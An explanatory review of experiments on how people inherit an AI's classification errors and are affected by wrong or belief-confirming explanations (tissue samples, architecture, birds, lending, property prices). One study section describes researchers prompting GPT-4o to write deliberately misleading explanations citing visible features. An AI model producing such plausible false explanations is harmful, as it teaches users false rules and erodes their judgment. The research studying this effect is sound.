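Users can easily check an answer by asking the same question again, which needs no special button. The three stored replies about the pirate ship named a boar, a crocodile and a wolf, so anyone who saw all three would have known that at least two were wrong, but each participant in the later film experiments could see only one. Comparing different models can also help. In the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, a character called Monica drives a Toyota Aygo. When asked what vehicle she drives, Step 3.5 Flash answered a Fiat 500, GPT-5.5 a scooter and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a Toyota Auris, while Gemini 3.5 Flash replied that she had no car of her own. A user who sees such conflicting answers can tell that some are wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because different models can make the same mistake.

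## Errors people keep making after the AI is gone: the tissue-sample experiments

People in the film experiments copied wrong answers while they could see a chatbot's replies. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after they lose its advice. Participants classified simple medical images, first with an AI that was always wrong about one type of image and then without it, in the *unaided phase*. An *inherited error* is an AI's mistake that a person keeps making in that phase.

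### The task

Each image represented a tissue sample from a patient who might have a made-up disease called Lindsay Syndrome. The image was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, scattered at random. Half of the participants learned that a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive and that one with more light cells was negative. The other half learned the reverse.

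The samples contained 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 70% or 80% dark cells. Vicente and Matute name each sample by its percentages of dark and light cells, so a 40/60 sample is 40% dark and 60% light. Before the main task, participants classified twelve practice samples and had to get at least five of the last six right.

In the aided phase of the first two experiments, participants saw 60 samples, ten of each type. A coloured label above each sample showed the AI's answer, positive or negative. The fictitious AI was right on 50 samples and wrong on all ten 40/60 samples, which it labelled positive although they had more light cells. A control group classified the same samples without labels.

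In the first experiment, the 40/60 samples were never among the first ten, so everyone with the AI saw it give ten right answers before its first mistake. Vicente and Matute arranged this to build some trust. They did not test an AI that failed from the start, and the kitchen-video results suggest people might have followed such an AI less.

The task was easy. In the second experiment, the control group classified nearly 99% of the first 60 samples correctly, compared with 83% for the AI. Anyone who looked at the cells could usually see when the AI was wrong.

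### Error rates with and without the AI

| Experiment | Group | 40/60 samples wrong, first phase | 40/60 samples wrong, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With AI | 22% | – |
| 1 | Alone | 7% | – |
| 2 | With AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2 | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 3 | Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

The first experiment, with 169 psychology students, had no unaided phase and showed only that people followed the wrong labels. The second had 199 participants recruited online and added an unaided phase of 25 samples. Once the AI was gone, people who had used it made about half as many errors on the 40/60 samples, but their error rate was still 13 percentage points higher than that of people who had never used it.

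In the third experiment, all 197 participants worked both with the AI and alone, on 40 samples each time, but in different orders. Ten of the 40 samples were of the 40/60 type, so this AI was right only 75% of the time. People who worked alone first got 93% of the 40/60 samples right, but when they then worked with the AI, they repeated its errors on 37% of them. They did no better with the AI than the group that started with it. They never worked alone again afterward, so the experiment doesn't show whether practicing first makes people less likely to keep making the AI's errors once it is gone.

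Vicente and Matute found that people who used the AI first did not make significantly fewer errors after losing it (p = 0.085), and took this as support for the idea that people inherit the AI's errors. But without a strict correction for multiple comparisons, the p-value would be about 0.005, so errors probably did fall a little, as they had in the second experiment. Better evidence for inheritance is that, when working alone, people who had already used the AI got 33% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 7% for people who had not yet used it.

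Individual error rates varied widely around the averages. If everyone in the second experiment had had the same 18% chance of error in the unaided phase, their error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 31 points, so some people must have repeated the AI's mistake often, while many others rarely or never made it.

### Carelessness or a learned rule?

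If the AI's help had made people lazy, they should have made mistakes on every kind of difficult sample, including both 60/40 and 40/60 samples, which are equally close to an even split. The next table gives the results for samples that people classified alone, either after using the AI or without having used it.

| Sample (dark/light) | Exp. 2, after AI | Exp. 2, never had AI | Exp. 3, after AI | Exp. 3, before AI |
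|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30, wrong | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60/40, wrong | 2% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 50/50, called positive | 58% | 43% | 74% | 53% |
| 40/60, wrong | 18% | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| 30/70, wrong | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

After using the AI, people in the third experiment got 33% of the 40/60 samples wrong but only 1% of the 60/40 samples, a difference that general carelessness cannot explain.

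A moved cutoff can explain the errors people keep making after the AI is gone. All of the AI's labels, right and wrong, fit the simple rule that a sample is positive if at least 40% of its cells are dark. Someone who picked up this rule would get the 40/60 samples wrong and every other type right. They would also call an evenly split sample positive.

Vicente and Matute tested this by adding 50/50 samples to the unaided phase. The instructions gave no answer for these, and the AI had never labelled any. People who had used the AI called more of them positive in both experiments. The smaller differences in the table also fit a lower cutoff, which would be further from the 60/40 samples and closer to the 30/70 samples.

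In two experiments from their 2026 follow-up, Vicente and Matute moved the AI's mistake to the 60/40 samples, and the inherited error moved too. In the last of those experiments, people who had used the AI without any warning later got 24% of the 60/40 samples and 6% of the 40/60 samples wrong. People who had never used it got 6% and 13% wrong, so the AI had reversed which type was harder. A quirk of eyesight that made one type look misleading could not explain this reversal.

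Vicente and Matute also consider whether people were just slow to return to careful work after the labels disappeared. If so, errors should have faded during the unaided phase, but in the third experiment they did not change significantly between the first and second halves of that phase. Slowness also wouldn't explain why people leaned towards the AI's answer on 50/50 samples.

It is less clear what people had learned, because nobody asked them afterwards what rule they were using. They had read the correct rule and passed a test on it, but some may have concluded that the disease could be present in a mostly light sample. Others may have begun to see finely balanced samples as darker than they were. The AI also labelled 40 of the 60 samples positive when only 30 were, so people may have got used to that share of positives and kept it up by calling doubtful samples positive.

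Asking participants separately for the majority colour and the diagnosis would help distinguish these possibilities. Only a person who answers "light" and still diagnoses the disease has clearly learned a false rule. The AI gave no reasons for its labels, so people who learned a rule had to work it out themselves, whereas an explanation can state a wrong rule outright.

Many participants who used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes: 58% in the second experiment and 81% in the third. Vicente and Matute asked only at the end, so some people may have realised late, or noticed a few of the errors and accepted the rest.

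### Medical students

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students, half of whom used the AI. While the AI's labels were visible, the students using it got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong, compared with 1% in the control group. In the unaided phase, the error rates were 26% and 1%. The students who had used the AI also gave the same kind of answer as the AI on 76% of the 50/50 samples, versus 39% for the control group.

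The students inherited the AI's error even though the task resembled their future work, which might have made them more cautious than the general public. The result is weak evidence about medical knowledge because the students were in their first or third year, the disease did not exist, and the rule concerned only the balance of two colours.

Vicente and colleagues also report a benefit that remained after the AI was removed. On the other types of sample, students who had used the AI made almost no errors in the unaided phase, while the control group got 2% wrong. The researchers interpret this as learning from the AI's good advice. However, a lowered cutoff would have a similar effect because it makes a 60/40 sample easier to classify, so the small gain may come from the same wrong rule that caused the errors.

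### Warning people first

The follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), tested whether a short warning could prevent inherited errors. Participants read the warning once, before the aided phase.

The first experiment gave 175 students different information about the AI's accuracy. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", a second group read that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. Both figures were rounded, as the AI was wrong on 17% of samples.

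The other two experiments used a general warning instead. All participants with the AI read that such systems can help reduce human error. Those in the warned groups also read that AI systems are not infallible and that "they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment added a control group who read the warning but never had the AI.

| Experiment | What people read | People | Errors with AI | Errors in the unaided phase |
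|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% wrong | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% correct | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, never had AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

The table shows errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong, which was 40/60 in the first experiment and 60/40 in the others. For the control group, both columns show work done without the AI.

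People who were warned made fewer errors in every comparison, but the evidence varies in strength. In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly over the whole task (p = 0.024) but not in the unaided phase alone (p = 0.13). Vicente and Matute recommend telling users the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. Their data lean that way, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

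In the second experiment, the general warning had a clear effect over both phases (p = 0.005). In the third, which repeated the second, the warning made almost no difference while people had the AI, and the drop in errors from 24% to 15% in the unaided phase was not significant. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced inherited errors, because unwarned people made significantly more errors than the control group and warned people did not. As with early and late errors in the legal-case experiment, that does not prove that the warned and unwarned groups differed from each other. A rough calculation from the published averages puts the warning's benefit at 9 percentage points, give or take 9.

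Across the three experiments, a warning lowered errors in the unaided phase by an average of about 12 points, give or take 5 (using the "20% wrong" group from the first experiment). The true benefit is probably smaller, because the paper leaves out an earlier experiment in which the same general warning had no detectable effect. Vicente Holgado (2024) reports that experiment in her doctoral thesis, *Herencia del sesgo*. She suspects that an unexpected difference between the two versions of the classification rule hid the benefit, and she changed the type of sample the AI got wrong before trying again.

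People who are warned still seem to inherit some of the AI's errors. In the third experiment, warned people made 9 points more errors in the unaided phase than people who had never used the AI, while unwarned people made 18 points more. The 9-point gap was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but its p-value would be about 0.04 without the correction.

The warnings also made no significant difference to how people judged the 50/50 samples. In the first experiment, people followed the AI's pattern on 45% of these samples after reading that 20% of its advice was wrong, and on 54% after reading no figure. In the second, they followed it on 59% with the general warning and 66% without it. People who have been warned may reject a label that is plainly wrong but still follow the AI's pattern when a sample is evenly split.

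### Knowing the error rate but not the errors

In the first warning experiment, students who saw no accuracy figure guessed afterwards that 22% of the AI's advice had been wrong. That was closer to the true 17% than either informed group's guess, yet these students followed the wrong labels most often. They had a fairly good idea of how often the AI was wrong, but not of which labels to reject.

None of the warnings told people that the AI tended to fail when the two colours were nearly balanced, either. A more specific warning might work better, but a developer can give one only after finding the weakness.

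General warnings can also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. In the first tissue-sample experiment, the warned groups did no worse on samples that the AI got right, but anyone who doubted a correct label could confirm it by looking at the cells, which users of real systems often cannot do.

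### Minutes, not weeks

The unaided phase began as soon as the aided phase ended, although the 2023 paper describes the AI's influence as long-term. In the follow-up's two online experiments, the whole session took about 14 minutes. The results therefore show that the error lasted for some minutes of continuous work. Vicente and colleagues call for new tests after a break long enough for short-lived effects to wear off.

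A break could weaken the error as people forget the AI's labels and remember the rule they first read. Months of daily use could instead strengthen it, since a hospital's AI might label thousands of images, compared with 60 in the experiment. In the experiments, people followed the AI's wrong labels more often in the second half of the aided phase than in the first, perhaps because they were tired or had come to trust it more.

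Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give a general way to measure what happens when people lose an algorithm. Their *skilling effect* compares people who have used an algorithm for every earlier decision, and now decide without it, with people who never had it:

skilling effect = average outcome after losing the algorithm − average outcome without ever having it

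A positive effect on accuracy means that people learned something useful, and a negative one means that they got worse. In the second 2023 experiment, the effect was about −13 percentage points for the 40/60 samples. It was only about −4 points when averaged over the four sample types in the unaided phase that had a right answer, because people did well on the other three. The damage from an inherited error therefore depends on how common the affected cases are.

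Wang and Baiocchi define the effect for the first decision after the algorithm is gone, so finding out how long it lasts would take further measurements. They propose trials that assign some people to have the algorithm throughout, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at different times. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

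### Would clinicians inherit an AI's errors?

Participants received no feedback after the practice samples, so those who had adopted the AI's rule saw no results that could show them it was wrong. A doctor may learn from a biopsy or a patient's later illness that a diagnosis was wrong, but often gets no such feedback about patients sent home as healthy. Researchers could tell some participants the right answers during the unaided phase to measure how quickly correction removes errors learned from the AI.

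People working alone were also far more accurate than the AI, so why would anyone use it? Vicente and Matute reply that organisations also adopt AI to make decisions faster, limit the effects of fatigue and cut staff costs. On harder tasks, users would have more trouble spotting the AI's mistakes and might absorb more of them. Trained clinicians, however, have years of experience and more reason to question a label that contradicts what they know.

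Evidence from other tasks and from professionals is still limited. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. They did 150 trials alone, then 300 in which they gave an answer, saw a biased AI's response and could change their answer. They switched on about a third of the trials where the AI disagreed with them, and interacting with the AI increased their own bias. This supports the tissue-sample results with a different task and research team.

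Adam and colleagues found that biased AI advice influenced experts' decisions about mental health emergencies, according to Vicente and colleagues. The experiment compared decisions made with and without advice, but did not test what the experts did after losing it. The closest evidence on clinicians is a 2024 case study by Kwong and colleagues, whose model predicted a kidney condition in children. Vicente and Matute report that a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing the model's predictions, apparently because they had worked out its criteria without meaning to. The case suggests that trained people can adopt a model's criteria, but not that they keep repeating its mistakes.

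## A right answer with a wrong explanation

The AI in the tissue-sample experiments gave some wrong labels and no reasons. An AI can also give a right answer with an *incorrect explanation*, a stated reason that is false or does not support the answer. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell the engineering student that a bar carries no force, but say the reason is that it is the shortest bar in the truss. The student's homework answer would be right, but using that rule on the next truss would give a wrong answer.

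In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such explanations make people perform worse while they work with an AI and after they stop using it. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. These architectural styles share some features, and most people know little about them.

### Sorting buildings by style

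Participants first read a short description of each style. Art Nouveau has flowing, asymmetrical lines that imitate nature. Art Deco has angular vertical lines, strong colours and materials such as chrome. Georgian buildings are strictly symmetrical, with brick or stone walls and a fan-shaped window above the door. Participants then classified six buildings alone, twelve in the main task, and six new ones alone. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

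In the main task, 40 people had no AI help, 40 saw only an AI's answer, 40 saw the answer with a correct explanation, and 40 saw it with an incorrect one. The AI's answer was always right. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the explanations. For the incorrect ones, the researchers told it to mislead readers while mentioning things visible in the photograph.

The study's preprint, *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a Georgian building. The correct explanation pointed to the symmetrical front, the evenly spaced sash windows and the doorway with classical columns. The incorrect one pointed to "strong vertical lines and the prominent emphasis on geometric forms", which are typical of Art Deco. A reader who believed it would learn that strong vertical lines are a Georgian feature, and might then call an Art Deco skyscraper Georgian.

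The explanation was only partly wrong. It also mentioned the symmetrical windows and the brickwork, which are Georgian features, so a reader could have learned something true from it.

Spitzer and colleagues studied how the explanations affected *procedural knowledge*, which is knowing how to do a task rather than knowing facts about it. They measured it by the share of buildings that participants classified correctly without help. At the end, participants also described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions for correctness.

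| What people saw | Right before | Right in main task | Right afterwards | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.2% | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

### Rejecting good advice

In the main task, people with incorrect explanations did worse than people with correct ones (p = 0.021). The AI was always right, so every error by someone who had its answer was under-reliance. People with incorrect explanations rejected the right answer for about 1.7 of the 12 buildings, compared with 0.9 for those with correct ones.

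Some of those rejections may have been sensible. Participants could reopen the style descriptions during the main task, and anyone who did might have seen that the explanation did not fit a Georgian building, which was a good reason to doubt the answer too. Rejecting a correct answer could lower their score in the main task, but noticing the mismatch could still protect them from learning the false rule.

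Joint performance was worse with incorrect explanations than with correct ones, but there was no detectable difference between incorrect explanations and the AI's answer alone.

### After the AI was gone

The evidence that incorrect explanations harm later unaided work is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the final test, people who had seen incorrect explanations scored 9.2 percentage points lower than people who had seen correct ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.085). Spitzer and colleagues counted this result in the preprint as support for their prediction that incorrect explanations reduce procedural knowledge. In the journal version, they concluded that the same figures did not support the prediction, although its abstract still reports impaired procedural knowledge.

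Even the 9.2-point gap overstates the effect of the explanations, because the people who later saw correct ones were already 6.7 points ahead in the first test. From the first test to the last, they improved by 13.8 points, compared with 11.2 for people who saw incorrect explanations, a difference of six answers out of 240. People who saw only the AI's answers also improved by 13.8 points, so the correct explanations seem to have added nothing to what people learned from the answers.

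The study does not rule out a real harm from incorrect explanations either. After correction for multiple comparisons, the data are compatible with anything from 17 points less improvement to 12 points more. The test was short, with six buildings per person, and came right after the main task in a session of about 15 minutes.

Spitzer and colleagues also point to the drop in scores when people lost the AI, which was 22.7 points after incorrect explanations and 20.0 after correct ones. The drop was 22.5 points for people who had seen no explanations, almost the same as after incorrect ones. The size of the drop mostly reflects how much the AI had been helping, because someone who copied its right answers would score well with it and worse without it, whatever they had learned.

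The clearest sign of harm is that people who had seen incorrect explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046). They also scored lower than people who had seen correct explanations and people who had no AI, but those differences could be due to chance. The incorrect explanations seem to have affected how well people could describe the styles more than how well they could sort the buildings.

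### The misinformation effect

Spitzer and colleagues call this harm a *misinformation effect*, a term from eyewitness research for when false information received after an event distorts a person's memory of it. In one experiment they cite, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) showed people slides of a traffic accident in which a car had stopped at either a stop sign or a yield sign. The researchers later asked some of them a question that mentioned the wrong sign, and those people were less likely to recognise the slide they had seen.

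The building study followed a similar sequence. People read a true description of each style, then saw false statements about the styles, and finally described what they knew. Eyewitness researchers compare misled people with people who received no false information. The closest match in the building study is the group that saw only the AI's answers, and that group described the styles better than the misled group.

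The parallel is incomplete, though, because nobody counted how often the false details appeared in people's descriptions. The language model deducted points for omissions as well as errors, so a low score could mean that someone had forgotten the fan-shaped window, not that they had come to believe Georgian buildings have strong vertical lines. Counting how many people listed Art Deco features under Georgian would show whether they had learned the false details.

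Sorting new buildings also differs from remembering an accident because it requires a general rule rather than the memory of one scene. People who had seen incorrect explanations sorted new buildings about as well as people who had seen only the answers. The name fits the written descriptions better than it fits the loss of procedural knowledge reported in the abstract.

### Experts, non-experts and birds

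How much harm a wrong explanation does may depend on whether the reader can recognise it as wrong. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023; final version 2024) with 136 people who identified bird species with an AI's help. XAI, or explainable AI, is the field that develops ways to show why an AI gave an answer. According to Spitzer and colleagues, the study showed that incorrect explanations can deceive people with no prior knowledge of the subject.

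*Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, gives an example in which an AI correctly identified a Cerulean Warbler but described it as having "a white belly and a grey head". The species does not have a grey head, but a beginner would probably not know that, and could take the right name as evidence that the description was right too.

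*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) compared two explanation formats in the same kind of task. It has the same authors and number of participants (136) as the earlier paper, so the two may describe the same people and should not count as independent evidence.

The researchers used a short bird quiz to class 83 participants as experts and 53 as non-experts. Everyone named 12 birds, first alone and then again after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. For some people, the explanation was a sentence about the bird's appearance. For others, it was the three photographs the AI had found most similar. The AI named six of the 12 birds correctly. For half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, the explanation did not fit the species the AI had named.

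Non-experts could name only about 7% of the birds alone, so they depended on the AI for nearly everything. With its help, their accuracy was:

| Format | Correct explanations | Incorrect explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 48.8% | 42.9% |
| Photographs | 49.3% | 36.7% |

These figures combine the AI's right and wrong answers. To isolate the right answers, the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's answer when they had first named a bird wrongly and the AI had named it correctly. Incorrect photographs lowered non-experts' switching rate by 26 percentage points, while incorrect sentences lowered it by only 3.

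This is probably because people could see that something was wrong with the photographs. When the AI's answer was right and its photographs were wrong, the three pictures showed a mixture of species 90% of the time. A beginner has no similar way to notice that a sentence about a grey head is false. Wrong sentences therefore did little to stop non-experts accepting a right answer, but they may have been more likely than wrong photographs to leave them with a false belief about the bird. The study didn't test people without the AI afterwards, so it cannot show what they learned.

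Wrong AI answers misled experts more often when the photographs offered as an explanation fit the answer. Experts who had first named a bird correctly kept their answer 57% of the time when the AI then gave a wrong name with photographs that did not fit it, but only 29% of the time when the photographs did fit. A visible mismatch between answer and explanation can usefully warn people that an answer is wrong, but it can also distract them when the answer is right.

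The 2025 paper only partly supports the plausible claim that non-experts suffer most from wrong explanations. Correct explanations helped non-experts accept right advice more than they helped experts (p = 0.001). But neither the correctness of explanations nor its interaction with expertise had a detectable effect on overall accuracy.

### Verbal and visual thinkers

Spitzer and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure participants' *cognitive style*, meaning whether they prefer to take in information as words or as pictures. Among people who read sentences, those with a verbal style had the largest gap in accuracy. They were right 63.5% of the time when explanations were correct and 51.0% when they were incorrect. For people with a visual style, the figures were 50.0% and 44.0%.

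Most of the gap among verbal people existed before they saw any explanation. Working alone, they named 43.8% of the birds that would come with correct explanations and 35.4% of those that would come with incorrect ones, so the second set was harder for them. With the AI's help, their accuracy rose by 19.8 points on the first set and 15.6 on the second. The explanations can therefore account for about 4 points of the 12.5-point gap. Judging by the percentages, this group probably had only about 16 people.

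The main analysis also found no sign that cognitive style changed how incorrect explanations affected accuracy. It did find that verbal people worked better with sentences and less verbal people with photographs (p = 0.044). That is some reason to offer both formats, but it isn't evidence that either group is easier to mislead.

### Explanations that are partly correct

Most real explanations are only partly right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied correctness in four steps to test whether understanding falls as explanations become less correct.

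The study's 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each curve was 200 points long and had many random bumps. The AI used only one stretch of 30 points, and chose class A if that stretch contained an added peak and class B if it contained an added valley. People could not easily pick out the right stretch by eye.

Coloured highlighting marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used, but didn't show which class it had chosen. One group saw highlighting that covered exactly the right stretch. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that stretch. The 70% overlap took a shift of just nine points.

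Participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 curves and saw the true choice after each one. They then predicted 20 more without feedback, as a test of their understanding. Guessing would get half of these right. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI was using.

| Overlap | People | Correct predictions | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
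| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Understanding fell as the explanations got worse, but unevenly. The drop in understanding between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance (p = 0.059), while the drop between 85% and 70% was significant (p = 0.006). Understanding barely changed between 70% and 55%, and the data rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which most of the benefit of a fully correct explanation is gone.

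A steady decline could produce much the same results. People at 70% overlap were only about four points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The first two drops were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, as one would expect if understanding declined evenly until people were nearly guessing.

Participants also differed in ways the averages don't show. With fully correct highlighting, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 choices, while many others stayed close to chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Poorer explanations seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone's predictions slightly worse.

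Many people did not realise how little they had understood. 40% of participants at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct highlighting. People's ratings of the explanations had little connection with how well they predicted unless the highlighting was fully correct.

Every participant saw highlighting, so the experiment cannot show whether misplaced highlighting is worse than none. The researchers also shifted the misplaced highlighting left or right at random, so people had no consistent false rule to learn. A real explanation that always pointed to the same wrong feature might do more harm.

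Baer and colleagues also used a different standard for a "correct" explanation. They tested whether it matched how the AI decides, whereas the building study tested whether it was true of the buildings. Baer and colleagues point out that an explanation can pass the first test and fail the second when an AI has learned a misleading pattern. If an AI did identify Georgian buildings by their vertical lines, telling users so would give them an accurate mental model of the AI. But it would also teach them something false about architecture if they took the AI's rule for a fact about buildings.

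### Checking more than the answers

A developer who checked only the answers of the AI in the building study would have given it a perfect score, whether or not its explanations were correct. The difference between correct and incorrect explanations appeared only when researchers looked at how people used them.

A test that checks only users' answers can also miss a false rule. If the rule gives the right answer for nine buildings out of ten, a test of six random buildings has about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of including none of the exceptions and so missing the problem. In the curve experiment, nine of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct highlighting described the wrong pattern. Some may have struggled to put the right pattern into words, but others may have been using a different rule that usually worked.

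A better check would compare each explanation with a reliable source and ask users to state the rule they have learned. It would also test them on cases where the false rule and the true one give different answers. For the building study, those cases would include Art Deco towers with strong vertical lines, which users who had learned the false rule would tend to call Georgian.

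## Explanations that strengthen what users already believed

An accurate explanation of how an AI works can leave people with false beliefs about the world, just as a false explanation can teach them a false rule. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran two experiments on *feature-based explanations*, which show how much each input, such as age or income, pushed a prediction up or down. They tested whether these explanations change people's own beliefs about which facts matter, and whether the changes last after people stop using the AI.

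### How a feature-based explanation works

Suppose an AI predicts a flat's asking price per square metre from its city and whether it has a balcony. With neither fact, it predicts the average, €9,600. It predicts €10,000 if given only the fact that the flat has a balcony, €8,600 if given only the fact that the flat is in Cologne, and €9,200 if given both.

The balcony therefore adds €400 if the AI receives that input first, but €600 if it receives the city first. A method called SHAP averages the two and assigns the balcony +€500. The same calculation gives −€900 for Cologne, and the explanation adds up: 9,600 + 500 − 900 = 9,200. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order or estimates that average.

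Another popular method, LIME, makes slightly altered copies of a case and runs the AI on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Both methods describe the AI's prediction for one case, and neither shows how much the price would rise if the owner built a balcony.

### Lending to strangers

In the first experiment, 607 people recruited online played a lending game for real money. In each round, they could keep 10 points or invest them with a borrower. The investor ended up with 20 points if the borrower repaid and none otherwise. Investing therefore paid off on average whenever the chance of repayment was above 50%. The borrowers were real people who had already decided whether to repay.

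Investors saw ten facts about each borrower, including personality traits, competitiveness, patience and whether the person had siblings. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 about new borrowers with an AI's predictions. About half also saw a LIME explanation, in which a green or red bar beside each fact showed how strongly it counted for or against repayment. Finally, everyone decided again about the first ten borrowers, without the AI. Nobody learned any results until the end.

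Bauer and colleagues inferred people's beliefs from their choices. If someone invested less often with competitive borrowers than with otherwise similar borrowers, competitiveness had a negative weight in that person's decisions. The researchers compared these weights before, during and after the AI's help.

The AI treated competitiveness as the strongest sign against repayment and patience as the strongest sign for it, and investors already leaned the same way. While the bars were visible, the weight investors gave to competitiveness rose by 240% and the weight they gave to patience rose by 95%. In the final decisions, the increases were still 149% and 59%.

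Investors had relied most on agreeableness, which barely affected the AI's predictions. The explanation bars reduced the weight investors gave it by 45%, but they returned to their old habit once the bars were gone. Seeing predictions without explanations caused no significant lasting change in any weight.

The explanations also made decisions worse:

| What people saw | Right before | Right with AI | Right afterwards |
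|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the damage involved decisions about highly competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, people with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people without them. Both groups had initially invested with these borrowers about 56% of the time. In their final decisions, the group with explanations did so 44.7% of the time and the other group 54.7%.

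Bauer and colleagues regard the belief about competitive borrowers as a misconception, because competitive borrowers repaid 77.4% of the time and other borrowers 79.8%. But the game used only 50 borrowers, about 19 of them highly competitive, so it could have missed a real difference of ten or even twenty percentage points in the wider population. The AI had learned its pattern from 1,054 other people.

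The decisions were more clearly mistaken. About 79% of borrowers repaid, so investing with everyone would have been right more often than the AI's predictions, which were right 69% of the time. A long red bar marked competitiveness as strong evidence against repayment, but the display gave no probabilities, so people could not see that repayment was still likely.

It is also unclear why people returned to agreeableness. They may have resisted an explanation that contradicted their beliefs, or a very short bar may be easier to forget than a long one.

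### Experts and the price of flats

The second experiment measured agreement more directly. Its 153 participants worked in the German property industry and had almost 14 years' experience on average. They estimated asking prices per square metre for real flats, which differed only in city (Frankfurt or Cologne), whether they had a balcony, and how many Green voters the district had (few, average or many).

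According to *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz's supplement to the study, each estimate within €500 of the real asking price earned a point, and the ten highest scorers won €100 each. The experts priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. Before and after this task, they used sliders to enter how much each of the three facts added to or took off the price of four other flats.

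On average, experts who saw explanations changed their slider answers by €299. The others changed theirs by about €166 whether or not they had seen predictions, so some of the change was ordinary inconsistency. Using a measure similar to the jail-time experiment's weight of advice, Bauer and colleagues estimated that the explanations moved beliefs about a quarter of the way towards the AI's figures.

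An explanation influenced an expert's later belief more when it agreed with the expert's earlier belief. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as agreeing if it had the same sign as the earlier belief, and about half did. The table shows the estimated weight of the explanation in the later belief.

| Earlier beliefs | Explanation disagreed | Explanation agreed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
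| Held with low confidence | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Held with high confidence | 0.15 | 0.45 |

This pattern fits *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it supports what one already believes. Confident and unconfident experts accepted explanations that matched their beliefs to about the same degree, but the confident experts seem to have resisted contradictory explanations more. That last difference is uncertain, because a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a p-value of about 0.11, and all these figures come from only 59 experts.

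Bauer and colleagues argue that someone following Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with them. This holds if the person already knows how reliable the AI is, but the experts received no feedback on its reliability. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a balcony raises prices, and thinks the AI's explanations are equally likely to be 90% reliable or no better than a coin toss. An explanation that agrees with the expert should raise their estimate of the chance that the AI is 90% reliable from 50% to 62%, while one that disagrees should lower it to 26%. Some of the experts' resistance to explanations that contradicted them may therefore have been reasonable, especially if they had good grounds for their confidence.

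People in other settings also favour advice that matches what they already think. *What's the Difference?* (2026) cites an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students trusted a mock AI's recommendation more when it matched their own first diagnosis. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), participants tended to prefer explanations that fitted their existing beliefs, such as the belief that income decides whether someone gets a loan.

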